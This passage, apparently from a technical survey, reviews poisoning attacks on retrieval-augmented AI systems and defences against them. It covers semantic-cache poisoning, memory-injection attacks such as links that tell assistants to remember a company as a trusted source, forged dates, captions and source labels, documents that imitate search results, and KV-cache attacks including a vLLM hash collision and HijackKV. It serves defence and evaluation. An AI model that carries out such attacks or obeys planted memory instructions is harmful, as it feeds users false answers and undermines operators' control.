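Here, k is the stored question, q is the new one, and the maximum is over all shortened versions s that the system tries. If a poisoned question has a similarity of 0.88 to the new question, and 0.97 after the system removes the attacker's addition, the Deletion Gain is 0.09. In an honest paraphrase, most words contribute to the meaning, so removing some might lower the similarity from 0.92 to 0.85, for a Deletion Gain of −0.07.

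The system doesn't know where the addition begins or ends, so it divides the stored question into four equal pieces, and separately into two-word pieces, and tries every run of consecutive pieces from each division. It computes the embeddings of these shortened versions when it saves the answer, so when a new question arrives, it only has to compare lists of numbers, without calling a model again.

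Harmless phrases such as "please answer briefly" also produce a Deletion Gain. The defence therefore includes an Answer Check, which tests whether the removed text influenced the stored answer. The check indicates a problem if removing the text makes the question less similar to the answer, or if the answer contains words from the removed text that aren't in the new question. The system rejects a match only if both tests indicate a problem. On stored questions with harmless instructions, Deletion Gain alone rejected 48% to 94% of valid matches. Adding the Answer Check reduced this to between 6% and 13%.

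The researchers compared defences on about 2,400 poisoned entries in three classes: CacheAttack entries, questions with a wrong answer added to the end, and questions rewritten to steer the model towards a wrong answer without an obvious addition. They set each defence to reject about 5% of valid matches.

| Defence | CacheAttack blocked | Added wrong answers blocked | Rewritten questions blocked | Added time per match |
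|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | None |
| *LaCache* | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4.4 s |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

CacheAttack is the easiest class to detect because its additions are so unlike normal questions. Fluent text that leads to a plausible wrong answer is harder to detect. Some undetected entries did no harm because they didn't match the victim's question or failed to make the model give the false answer. With the new defence, 0.6% of the rewritten questions resulted in a successful attack, compared with 30.0% without any defence.

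LaCache performs much worse here than in its own paper. One likely reason is that these tests used wrong answers to factual questions, which can be worded similarly to the true answers. LaCache's own tests included advertisements, refusals and malicious content, which usually look different from a genuine answer. The time in the table is for the version of LaCache without the small drafting model.

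The range of 82.0% to 98.2% is for one embedding model, E5. On the rewritten questions, the block rate was 79.8% with BGE, 73.5% with GTE and 70.5% with MiniLM. The researchers designed that class of attack themselves, and three of them had worked on CacheAttack, so an independent test would be useful. They did try attacks that adapted to the defence. The strongest, designed to reduce the Deletion Gain directly, succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% against an undefended cache.

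The defence relies on the model answering any innocent version of the question correctly, which a RAG system may not do. If the search returns a false passage, an employee can ask a normal question and get a false answer, which the cache then saves. The stored question contains no suspicious text to find. The defence also relies on the stored question including everything the attacker wrote, so it could miss an attack from earlier in a conversation if the cache saves only the last message.

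### Separate caches and their cost

A simpler way to stop one user from poisoning another's answers is to give each user a separate cache. An attacker with an ordinary account could then poison only their own answers. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its design rules for caches, which require different users or groups to have different keys, even for identical questions.

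Giving each user a separate cache saves much less work than sharing one. If 1,000 employees each ask the same question once, a shared cache requires one model call, while separate caches require 1,000. Wu, Wang and colleagues observe that one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly, so most of the benefit comes from sharing. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* adds that separate caches store many near-identical entries, but it doesn't measure the lost efficiency.

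One compromise is a cache for each department. With 20 departments of 50 people, the same 1,000 questions would need 20 calls to the model, and a poisoned entry could reach at most 50 people. Separate caches also suit companies whose departments have access to different documents, because a cache shared by everyone could give someone an answer based on a file they aren't allowed to open. Another option is to fill a shared cache with reviewed answers to common questions and prevent users from adding to it.

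If a service needs a shared cache that all users can write to, it can have a language model review each match. In tests by Wu, Ying and colleagues, a small model reduced the average rate of poisoned matches from 66% to 27%. They estimate the review adds 0.2 to 3 seconds before the answer begins. GPTCache's maintainers have accepted their patch, which lets operators turn on this review and choose the model.

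### Memories that an attacker can write

An assistant may apply a preference saved in its memory to any related request, whereas a poisoned cache entry matters only when someone asks a question similar to the cached one. Xu and colleagues list three attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to influence what it later retrieves, plans or does.

The attacks differ in the access they require. AgentPoison (2024) assumes that the attacker can add a few records directly to the agent's memory or document collection. The attacker in MINJA (2025) can only send questions, worded so that the agent itself saves harmful records and later uses them for other people's requests. In MemoryGraft (2025), material that the agent reads during a task, such as a project file, leads it to save false examples of successful work, which it then imitates.

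In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses had tried to influence the memories of ordinary chat assistants. Their websites had buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary of the page, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some requests included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to save. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

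Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. The prompts came from 31 real companies in fields such as health, finance and law. Free tools for making the buttons were available online.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The report is therefore good evidence that companies are trying to manipulate assistants' memories, but not of how often they succeed.

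Separating users doesn't prevent this attack, because the instruction arrives through the victim's own account. It appears in the box where the user normally types, so a rule to trust the user's messages and distrust web pages would let it through. An assistant could show the exact text and ask for confirmation before it saves a memory from a link. This would interrupt people who want the assistant to remember things automatically, and some would probably approve the request without reading it.

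Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead, review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Users who have clicked a suspicious link can also clear the whole memory, but this also deletes their genuine preferences. Microsoft provides companies with searches that look for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These searches could miss instructions that are worded differently or hidden in a document instead of a link.

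### Memories that outlast their source

Deleting a false document may not delete a memory that came from it. The memory is new text, often the assistant's own summary, and the system may store it separately from the document index. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, users view and delete saved memories on a separate settings page. Removing every passage with the document's identifier won't remove a memory that lacks that identifier.

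Suppose an employee's assistant reads the false travel policy and saves the note "meal limit: $90". The company can restore the correct policy and rebuild the index, but the note may remain, and the assistant could use it instead of the policy because it looks like something the employee said.

To prevent this, the system would have to record which document and version each memory came from. When the document changed, the system could delete the memory or check it against the new version. Deleting a memory is harder than deleting an extraction, which comes from a single file. A memory may combine several documents with the user's own remarks, so deleting it could remove correct information too. A memory may also come from a cached answer, and the system can then trace it to a document only if the cache recorded that answer's sources.

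## Altered source metadata, 2026

Source metadata is stored data, so someone with write access can falsify it. An attacker can change a document's date, author, caption or access label without changing its text, so checks that compare the text with the original find nothing wrong. The damage depends on how the system uses the metadata.

| Use of metadata | Example | Effect of a false label |
|---|---|---|
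| Filtering: choosing which documents the search may return | Search only policies marked "current" | The search leaves out the right document or includes a wrong one |
| Ranking: putting the results in order | Newer documents rank higher | A document enters or drops out of the top k |
| Prompting: telling the model about the source | "Source: Ministry of Health" | The model gives a claim too much or too little weight |

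### Filters

Metadata filters are a common form of access control. The system attaches permissions to each document or passage and searches only those the user may open (*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, 2026). Filters can also narrow a search by topic. The company described in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) uses one to restrict a search to articles about the right group of products. That filter runs before the search and doesn't affect the ranking.

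A filter either admits a document or excludes it, so a single false label can keep a genuine passage out of the results, however relevant it is. An inserted false passage, by contrast, still has to rank in the top k. False labels also weaken defences that rely on a vote, because one fewer passage supports the true answer. The attacker needs write access to the metadata, or an upload form that lets contributors choose their own labels.

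A shared system realistically needs filters, since similarity search doesn't check permissions. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), retrieval without a permission check returned another customer's data in 98–100% of probes.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) criticises the usual practice of filtering results in the application's code after the search. In a simulation of 1,000 queries with typical programming errors, this practice leaked data in about two queries (0.2%). When the database applied the filter to each row, no data leaked. The difference is small and depends on which errors the researchers chose to simulate, but such errors do occur in real software.

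According to Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, inserted user-supplied values into its filter queries without escaping special characters. A logged-in user could therefore change the filter's meaning and reach documents it was supposed to exclude. Versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 fixed the flaw in March 2026.

These are confidentiality failures, but the same filters limit the spread of false documents. If employees can upload files to a private area, a working filter keeps a false file uploaded there out of everyone else's searches.

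### Expired documents marked as current

Suppose the company once had a $90 meal limit and marked that travel policy as expired when the $60 policy replaced it. If an attacker swaps the two policies' status labels, the search excludes the $60 policy and returns the $90 one. The assistant then answers "$90" and cites a genuine company document.

A hash of each document's text would not reveal such a swap, because the hash doesn't cover the label. A rule that only one version of a document may be current would catch a single altered label, but not a swap.

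The text of an old document often doesn't show that it is out of date, because its author believed it was current. The test documents in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) imitate such documents. They read as authoritative, and only the date field shows that they are out of date. If somebody alters that field, neither the model nor a reader can tell from the document that it is out of date.

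*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) proposes a way to measure how well a model takes expiry into account. The researchers give the model the same genuine document with two different dates for the question, one when the document was valid and one after something had superseded it. The measure is

G = R(valid) − R(expired)

where R is how often the model gives the document's answer. If a model did so 95% of the time while the document was valid and 70% of the time after it expired, G would be 0.25. A perfect model would have a G of 1. But this ability depends on correct dates. Given a false expiry date, the perfect model would treat the old document as valid and repeat its answer every time.

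Answers can also depend on a text's collection date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) studies this effect by assigning dates to Wikipedia text.

### Dates and titles in the ranking

Embedding metadata with each passage can improve retrieval. In one test in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the search found the right context among its top five results for 33% of questions using the text alone, and for 55% when metadata preceded each passage. False metadata can presumably raise the rank of a less relevant passage in the same way.

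Dates affect the ranking when a language model reorders search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* with 129 queries and seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each model first ranked 100 passages without dates. The researchers then added invented publication dates, in one-year steps from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and asked the model to rank the passages again.

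All seven models ranked passages higher when the passages were given newer dates. The ten highest-ranked passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and one passage moved by 95 places. The average effect is modest, since a model that ranked by date alone would have made the top ten 90 years newer. But an attacker needs only one passage to rise. When the researchers compared pairs of equally relevant passages and gave the newer date to the one the model had not chosen, the model switched to that passage in up to 25% of cases on average. Larger models were less affected than smaller ones, but all were affected. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

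Website owners have long changed "last updated" dates to rank higher in search results. An attacker can use the same trick with almost no effort against a RAG system that takes the date from the page.

### False captions on genuine images

Some RAG systems search images as well as text. They store each image with a caption, and a model such as CLIP converts both into embeddings that the system can compare with a question. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) describes an attack on such systems that works by altering only the captions. The attack, MM-MEPA, suits collections in which the images are fixed but many people can edit the descriptions, such as product listings and news archives.

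They assume that the system ranks an image I with caption t for a question q by a weighted score:

score = α × sim(q, I) + (1 − α) × sim(q, t)

Here, sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of the image. The attacker can't change the image, so the first part of the score is fixed. The attack therefore looks for a false caption with the highest possible sim(q, t), but only among captions that satisfy

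sim(I, t) ≥ τ

This condition requires the caption's fit with the image to stay at or above a chosen threshold, τ. Without it, a system could detect the attack by looking for captions that poorly match their images. In the experiments, a language model wrote several plausible captions that contained a wrong answer. Software discarded those below the threshold and, of the rest, kept the one most similar to the question.

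The following invented example uses α = 0.5, τ = 0.20 and an image whose similarity to the question is 0.30.

| Caption | Similarity to the image | Similarity to the question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| First false caption | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60, but below the limit |
| Second false caption | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The attacker has to give up the first false caption, but the second false caption still outscores the genuine one by 0.10. Both captions belong to the same image, so the image's part of the score cancels out and the lead is (1 − α) × (0.80 − 0.60). Giving the image more weight shrinks the lead but doesn't remove it unless α is 1, in which case the ranking ignores captions.

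Edemacu and Shokri used 230 questions from the MultimodalQA benchmark and 2,511 from WebQA. For each question, they added one false caption to the collection and left the genuine entries in place. They combined four retrieval models with two answering models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The answering model received only the top result for MultimodalQA and the top two for WebQA. The ranges in the table cover the results from both answering models.

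| Retrieval model | MultimodalQA: right image found before the attack | MultimodalQA: attack success rate | WebQA: right image found before the attack | WebQA: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97% | 40–50% | 66% | 52–65% |
| FLAVA | 69% | 37–48% | 68% | 52–64% |
| OpenCLIP | 98% | 40–53% | 79% | 55–67% |
| SigLIP | 15% | 73–92% | 16% | 24–25% |

The paper's headline figures are attack success rates above 91% on MultimodalQA and 66% on WebQA. The MultimodalQA figure comes from SigLIP, which found the right image for only 15% of the questions before the attack, so hardly anyone would use it for this kind of search. With the other three retrieval models, the success rate on MultimodalQA was between 37% and 53%.

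Even these rates are probably too high. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer appeared in the false caption, whether or not the model had received that caption. With CLIP and BLIP-2, the search returned the false caption for 40% of the MultimodalQA questions, but the success rate was 50%. Some of the successes must have been coincidences, such as a wrong guess that happened to match a word in the caption.

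The fall in accuracy is better evidence. On WebQA, the systems using CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP answered 35–39% of questions correctly without the attack and 5–8% with it. With CLIP, the two retrieved results included the false caption for 89% of questions and a correct image with its genuine caption for 53%. The model must therefore have received both for at least 42% of questions, and it seldom answered from the genuine caption.

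Neither defence that Edemacu and Shokri tried helped much. Rewording the questions lowered the highest success rates only to 87% and 63%. Comparing images with their captions failed because the attack selects for false captions that fit the images about as well as the genuine ones do.

BLIP-2 and LLaVA date from 2023. A current model might notice that a caption contradicts the picture if the question is about something visible, such as the style of a singer's earrings in one of the paper's examples, but the image is less help with a name or a date. The systems also retrieved only one or two items, so a single false caption made up at least half of the evidence. It might have less influence among ten results. On the other hand, Edemacu and Shokri only added false entries, and someone who edited an existing caption would also remove the genuine one.

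### Whether models use source labels

False source information in a prompt does harm only if the model uses it. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) tested this by splitting passages into single facts and adding one layer of metadata at a time. The table shows how much each layer changed F1 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

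| Added layer | TempLAMA: facts that change over time | MuSiQue: questions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Dates between which the fact was valid | +0.220 | −0.013 |
| Confidence scores and notes on conflicts | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| Source address, extraction date and number of checks | −0.011 | +0.049 |

Including source details improved performance on MuSiQue and reduced it on TempLAMA. However, about 40% of the MuSiQue gain came from removing a distracting identifier at the same step, and the paper reports the TempLAMA loss as −0.011 in its results table but −0.040 elsewhere.

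Zerhoudi and colleagues also inverted all the confidence scores, so that the most reliable facts had the lowest. Accuracy on 3,000 questions didn't change, so an attacker would apparently gain nothing by forging such scores.

This may no longer hold if the operator tells the model to use the scores. When the model was told to weigh facts by confidence, the share of responses mentioning the scores rose from 14% to 70%, and F1 on TempLAMA fell by 0.192 although nobody had forged anything. In one case, the model was asked which team an American football player belonged to in 2012. It chose his former team because that fact had a higher score, even though the dates pointed to his new one. The instruction would probably also make the scores worth forging.

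Dates are a more promising target. The models referred to them in about half of their responses without being told to, and correct dates improved the answers on TempLAMA more than anything else. Zerhoudi and colleagues didn't test false dates, but a model that relies this much on correct dates will presumably rely on false ones too.

The models almost never mentioned sources in their reasoning, even when told to cite them for each claim. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that models can't use this information. But a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affected its answer, and two other studies found an effect.

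In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues labelled each passage as written by a human or a language model. They then asked GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions and cite the passages they used. Only one passage per question contained the answer. In one test, humans had written all the passages and only the labels varied.

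| Model | Label on the passage with the answer | Label on the other passages | Citations to the right passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Human | Language model | 57% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | Language model | Human | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Human | Language model | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Language model | Human | 66% | 79% |

Across all the tests, the labels changed citation quality by 3% to 18%, and all three models favoured passages labelled as human-written. The effect on the answers was small and inconsistent. A false author label may therefore be more likely to change which document an answer cites than to change the answer's content.

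Source labels can affect the answer itself when two sources contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of records about invented people, companies and buildings. The records in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers then attributed each record to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer.

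Of the 13 models, 11 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a record with a named source to one marked "No source available", so an attacker could benefit from adding any name. They also favoured newspapers with a higher stated circulation and social media accounts with more followers, and an attacker can invent these numbers as easily as a name. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

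These findings are compatible with those of Zerhoudi and colleagues. Schuster and colleagues gave the model no basis for choosing except the source, whereas an ordinary question often has one passage that clearly answers it. Source labels probably matter most when two passages are equally plausible, such as when they differ only in an altered figure.

### Ranking by type of source

Since models weigh sources inconsistently, an operator might prefer to have the search software do it by a fixed rule. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source:

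score = similarity × reliability

The reliability scores were chosen by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for text written by AI. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Document | Label | Similarity | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine guideline | Government | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| False article, honest label | AI-generated | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
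| False article, forged label | Peer-reviewed | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

When the search weighs sources, the false article scores far below the guideline if it is correctly labelled. A forged label lets it outscore the guideline by 0.09, compared with 0.05 in a search that ignores sources, so weighing sources as a defence then increases the attacker's advantage.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on ten medical questions and 120 documents, ten of which contained false or misleading claims. Among the top five results for each question, the share of relevant documents rose from 48% to 72% (12 more documents), while the share of false ones fell only from 32% to 28% (two fewer). The method mostly replaced off-topic documents. For two of the questions, it returned more false documents than the ordinary search.

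The false documents in this test all had honest labels, so even the small reduction was achieved under favourable conditions. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the scores could avoid the penalty by using a label with a higher score, and they found documents with forged labels harder to suppress. The rule can also hide accurate information that comes from a low-scoring source, such as a patient's early report of a side effect.

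### Labels that a document can imitate

An attacker can sometimes forge a label without access to the metadata. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) points out that labels and passages often reach the model in the same prompt, so the model may have no reliable way to tell a label from a passage that imitates one. The attacker in that paper can only write something the system might retrieve, such as a support ticket or a wiki entry, and tries to get the model to copy secret-looking text that it has instructions to withhold.

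MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes a version of this technique. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes an attacker putting a false document inside an ordinary one and making it look like a separate search result, which can have its own title, author and creation date. The search returns one passage, but the model may read it as two documents, one of them apparently from a trusted source. Security researchers have used the technique in an exercise against Microsoft Copilot. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* lists false entries, misleading information and malicious instructions as kinds of content that an attacker might plant.

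The false document has no record of its own in the database. MITRE notes that it can therefore escape monitoring tools and that an operator can't delete it directly. Filters and reliability scores don't apply to it either, because they use the metadata of the document that contains it. A vote such as RobustRAG's should limit the damage, because the false document still counts as part of the passage it appears in.

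Before building the prompt, the system can remove any text in the passages that looks like its own labels. This helps against exact copies, but a sentence such as "The finance department confirmed this in March" can make a claim seem authoritative without imitating any format. Telling the model which labels to trust is also unreliable, because the instruction and the false label are in the same prompt.

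It is safer to set labels outside the document and filter on them before passing any text to the model. The software that collects a file can record which folder or website it came from, and store the author and date given in the file separately as unverified claims. The database can then exclude documents the user isn't allowed to open and expired documents, even if their text describes them as current. *Securing the Agent* recommends enforcing permissions on the server during the search, so that the decision doesn't depend on the model.

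Filtering by metadata labels doesn't protect against someone who can edit the labels. Write access to them therefore needs restrictions at least as strict as those on the text, and software can ignore labels without a valid signature, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes for the capture dates of photographs. Somebody also has to keep the labels up to date. If nobody marks an old policy as expired, the filter will let it through even if nobody attacks the system.

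## Cached model computations, 2025 and 2026

A passage with correct text and metadata can still lead to a wrong answer if the system reuses a model's earlier computations on it. The keys and values stored for a passage in a KV cache depend on the text before it in the prompt as well as on the passage itself. An attacker who supplies that earlier text can therefore change the cached keys and values without changing the passage.

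### Identical words, different numbers

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, it computes a key and a value for every token from that token's current state, which is a list of numbers. It then updates the state with a weighted sum of the values of that token and all the tokens before it:

update for token t = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

Here, v₁ to vₜ are the values, and the weights a₁ to aₜ add up to 1. The model sets the weights by comparing token t with the keys. In the first layer, a token's value depends only on the token itself. From the second layer on, the states contain information from earlier text, so the keys and values do too.

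Suppose a passage consists of a single token with a value of 4. If the model processes it alone, its attention weight is 1 and the update is 4. If another token with a value of 0 comes first and each token has a weight of 0.5, the update is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. The next layer therefore computes the same passage's key and value from a different state.

*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by putting various texts before the same passage. On average, the passage's keys changed by about 50% and its values by about 25% compared with processing it alone. In a separate test, randomly changing the cached numbers by 20% was enough to alter the model's output.

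Checking a passage's text therefore can't show whether its cache is safe. The assistant could answer "$90" from a contaminated cache even if every stored copy of the travel policy gives the $60 limit and the passage's hash matches.

### Reuse after an identical prefix

Reusing cached computations is sound if the new prompt is identical to the old one from the first token to the end of the cached part, known as the prefix. The same model would compute the same numbers again, so loading them saves time without changing the answer. But the software must recognise an identical prefix reliably, and many programs compare hashes instead of the text itself.

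vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, 16 tokens long by default, and gives each block a cache key:

cache key of block i = hash(cache key of block i − 1, tokens of block i, extras)

According to vLLM's documentation, the extra values in each cache key include hashes of any images. Each key also includes the previous block's key, so changing the first block changes every later key. The last key therefore identifies the whole prefix, as long as no two different inputs produce the same hash.

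CVE-2025-25183, a flaw in vLLM, made cache keys easier to predict. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) explains that vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which since Python 3.12 has returned a fixed number for "None", Python's marker for a missing value. Before that, the number differed each time vLLM started. Someone who knew a prompt in use could therefore look for a different prompt with the same cache key and submit it first. vLLM would then use the computations cached from the attacker's prompt when it processed the known prompt.

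The advisory rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. It estimates that a cache of 50,000 prompts with 300 tokens each would have an accidental collision about once in a trillion requests. This is consistent with a 64-bit hash, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible results. The cache would hold about 940,000 blocks and each new prompt about 19, so a collision would occur about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ / (940,000 × 19) requests, which is roughly a trillion.

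A deliberate search is much faster. Wu, Ying and colleagues found a collision for vLLM 0.6.4 in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, for about $0.05. vLLM reused the planted entry every time, and the model followed a malicious system prompt instead of the genuine one (the operator's standing instructions). The attacker must know the exact start of the target prompt and must act when the cache holds no genuine entry, a condition that is difficult to meet if the prompt is in constant use. Even so, the rating seems too low for a shared service whose system prompt is public.

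Wu, Ying and colleagues examined seven serving programs with prefix caches and listed five as vulnerable to such collisions, including Hugging Face's TGI and ByteDance's AIBrix. SGLang avoids the problem by finding the longest match among stored token sequences instead of relying on a hash.

vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2, in February 2025, by starting the hashes from an unpredictable value. NIST's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* lists no workaround for older versions. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about a trillion messages, costing $88 million, to find a collision against a random starting value.

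The advisory called a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 the best protection but noted that it would take more time and memory. The extra time is small. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a post on vLLM's forum, hashing 50,000 tokens took 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256 and 0.83 milliseconds with the built-in function. SHA-256 has been vLLM's default since version 0.11.

### Reuse at any position

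Reusing cached computations for identical prefixes saves little work in RAG. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* that retrieved passages usually follow text specific to one user, such as a conversation history. A single different token in that text prevents any match after it. Even without such text, the same five passages can appear in 120 different orders.

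CacheBlend, a research system, looks up each passage by its text and loads the cached keys and values wherever the passage appears in a prompt. A fixed calculation can correct the keys for the passage's new position, but it can't remove the influence of the text that preceded the passage when it was cached. CacheBlend therefore recomputes the keys and values for some of the tokens in the new prompt.

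The mismatch causes errors even without an attacker. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues reused cached computations for 30% of the context, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points across three models and four sets of questions. Recomputing 10% of the reused tokens with CacheBlend's method reduced the loss to between 1 and 9 points. HijackKV, published in July 2026, showed that an attacker could use the mismatch to choose the answer. Until then, engineers had treated it as an accuracy problem.

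The attacker sends the service a request that puts their own text before a passage other people are likely to use. The service saves its computations for that passage in a shared cache, under a key made only from the passage's words. When another user's prompt contains the passage, the service loads the computations contaminated by the attacker's text, even though that text isn't in the user's prompt.

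This attack requires no access to the cache, the document collection or the victim's question. In the main tests, however, the attacker prepared the text using a copy of the target model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B on 200 questions from each of four datasets, two of them medical. The contaminated numbers covered 30% of the context, and the system recomputed either none or 10% of them.

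The paper's headline success rate of 94% counts any change to the model's answer. The model gave the attacker's chosen false answer in about 90% of cases on average, ranging from 75% to 100%. The second rate is the better measure because reusing cached computations could also change an answer through ordinary error.

Several changes to the conditions weakened the attack. The tests below used HotpotQA:

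- With contaminated numbers for only 10% of the context, the false answer appeared in 53% to 81% of cases, depending on the recomputation method.
- After 1,024 tokens of unrelated conversation, the average success rate was 55%.
- When the attacker prepared the text on Llama-3.1-8B and attacked another model, the rate was about 37% for Llama-3.3-70B and 13% for two much smaller models.
- When the earlier text was an ordinary false statement instead of one optimised for the attack, the rate was 23.5%. Random text never produced the chosen answer.

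The attacker also needs to poison a passage before a genuine entry for it is cached. A popular passage probably has one already, while few people will load an obscure one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore consider moderately shared material, such as internal documents and code files, the most practical target. They did not test the attack on a production service or with realistic traffic.

### Reused reasoning

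Some experimental systems also save the KV caches of a model's earlier answers and load them for similar questions. If the model reasoned at length before an answer, that reasoning still influences the answer's cached values after the system discards the reasoning itself.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack on this design. The attacker uses only the chat interface, without access to the model's internals or the store, and decides which of their own conversations to save. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on difficult science questions (GPQA) and programming tasks (MBPP and BigCodeBench). An attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's option or wrote code that behaved as the attacker wanted.

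| Model | Later question | GPQA | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Identical | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Related | 24% | 44% | 28% |
| GLM-4-9B | Identical | 79% | 71% | 77% |
| GLM-4-9B | Related | 22% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Identical | 46% | 40% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Related | 20% | 37% | 22% |

The results for related questions on GPQA are weak evidence. Each question has four options, so a model guessing at random would choose the attacker's option 25% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the models sometimes chose it without a poisoned cache. The programming results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to produce a specific unwanted behaviour by chance.

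Even those rates may be higher than an attacker could achieve in practice. The researchers built the store offline from their attack samples, and the system loaded the three closest entries for each question. In a store with many genuine entries, some of the three loaded would probably be harmless.

To isolate the effect of the discarded reasoning, Zhu and colleagues compared two caches of the same saved answer, one computed after the misleading reasoning and one computed from the answer alone. The first produced the attacker's result more often for every model and dataset. The discarded reasoning therefore contributed to the attack's success, but so did the saved answer, which itself contained the false result.

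This makes the attack easier to detect than HijackKV, at least in principle. A detector for injected instructions flagged only 1% of the saved answers, but it wasn't designed to recognise factual errors. A reviewer who knew the right answer could have rejected many of them from the text alone.

Zhu and colleagues also ran HijackKV on the same tasks and found success rates of 2% to 68%. Their own attack did better in eight of nine comparisons. They used different tasks and a smaller search than Zhang, Wang and colleagues did, so the difference between the two papers' figures for HijackKV mainly shows how much these rates depend on the set-up.

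### Exposure of deployed systems

A system is most exposed if it reuses passages at any position, shares the cache between users and saves computations from users' own requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues name LMCache, caching software that grew out of CacheBlend, as a commercial example of reuse at any position. Sun and colleagues observed such reuse when they ran vLLM with LMCache, but their study concerns a different risk, in which an attacker reconstructs another user's private prompt from response times.

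vLLM's standard prefix cache by itself reuses only identical prefixes. Wu, Ying and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google's Gemini also use prefix caching by default, but outsiders can't inspect how these services compute cache keys. None of these studies shows which companies combine all three practices, so the number of exposed services is unknown.

### Remedies and their costs

For a document collection, the most direct remedy is to process each passage alone when it enters the store. The cached numbers then depend only on the passage and the model, so checking the passage's text is useful again, and the operator can verify a suspicious entry by recomputing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HijackKV is less applicable to such systems.

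The disadvantage is that the model processes each passage without its context. If a passage begins "This limit does not apply abroad", its cached numbers don't include which limit it means. The model can still connect the passages when it processes the question, but perhaps less well. None of these studies measured this loss separately.

Partial recomputation restores some of the context, but it is a poor defence if the cache is already contaminated. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA using CacheBlend's method.

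| Share of reused tokens recomputed | Accuracy without an attack | HijackKV success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% |
| 10% | 68% | 89% |
| 20% | 71% | 81% |
| 30% | 72% | 73% |
| 40% | 72% | 55% |
| 50% | 72% | 38% |

Accuracy was 73% without any cache reuse. Recomputing 30% of the tokens therefore recovers nearly all the lost accuracy but still lets most attacks succeed, so an operator who relied on accuracy to choose the share would recompute too few tokens. With two other methods, recomputing 80% lowered the attack success rate to about 12%, with 3.5 to 4 times the overhead of recomputing 20%. An attacker who prepares for recomputation can also regain up to 19 percentage points of the success rate.

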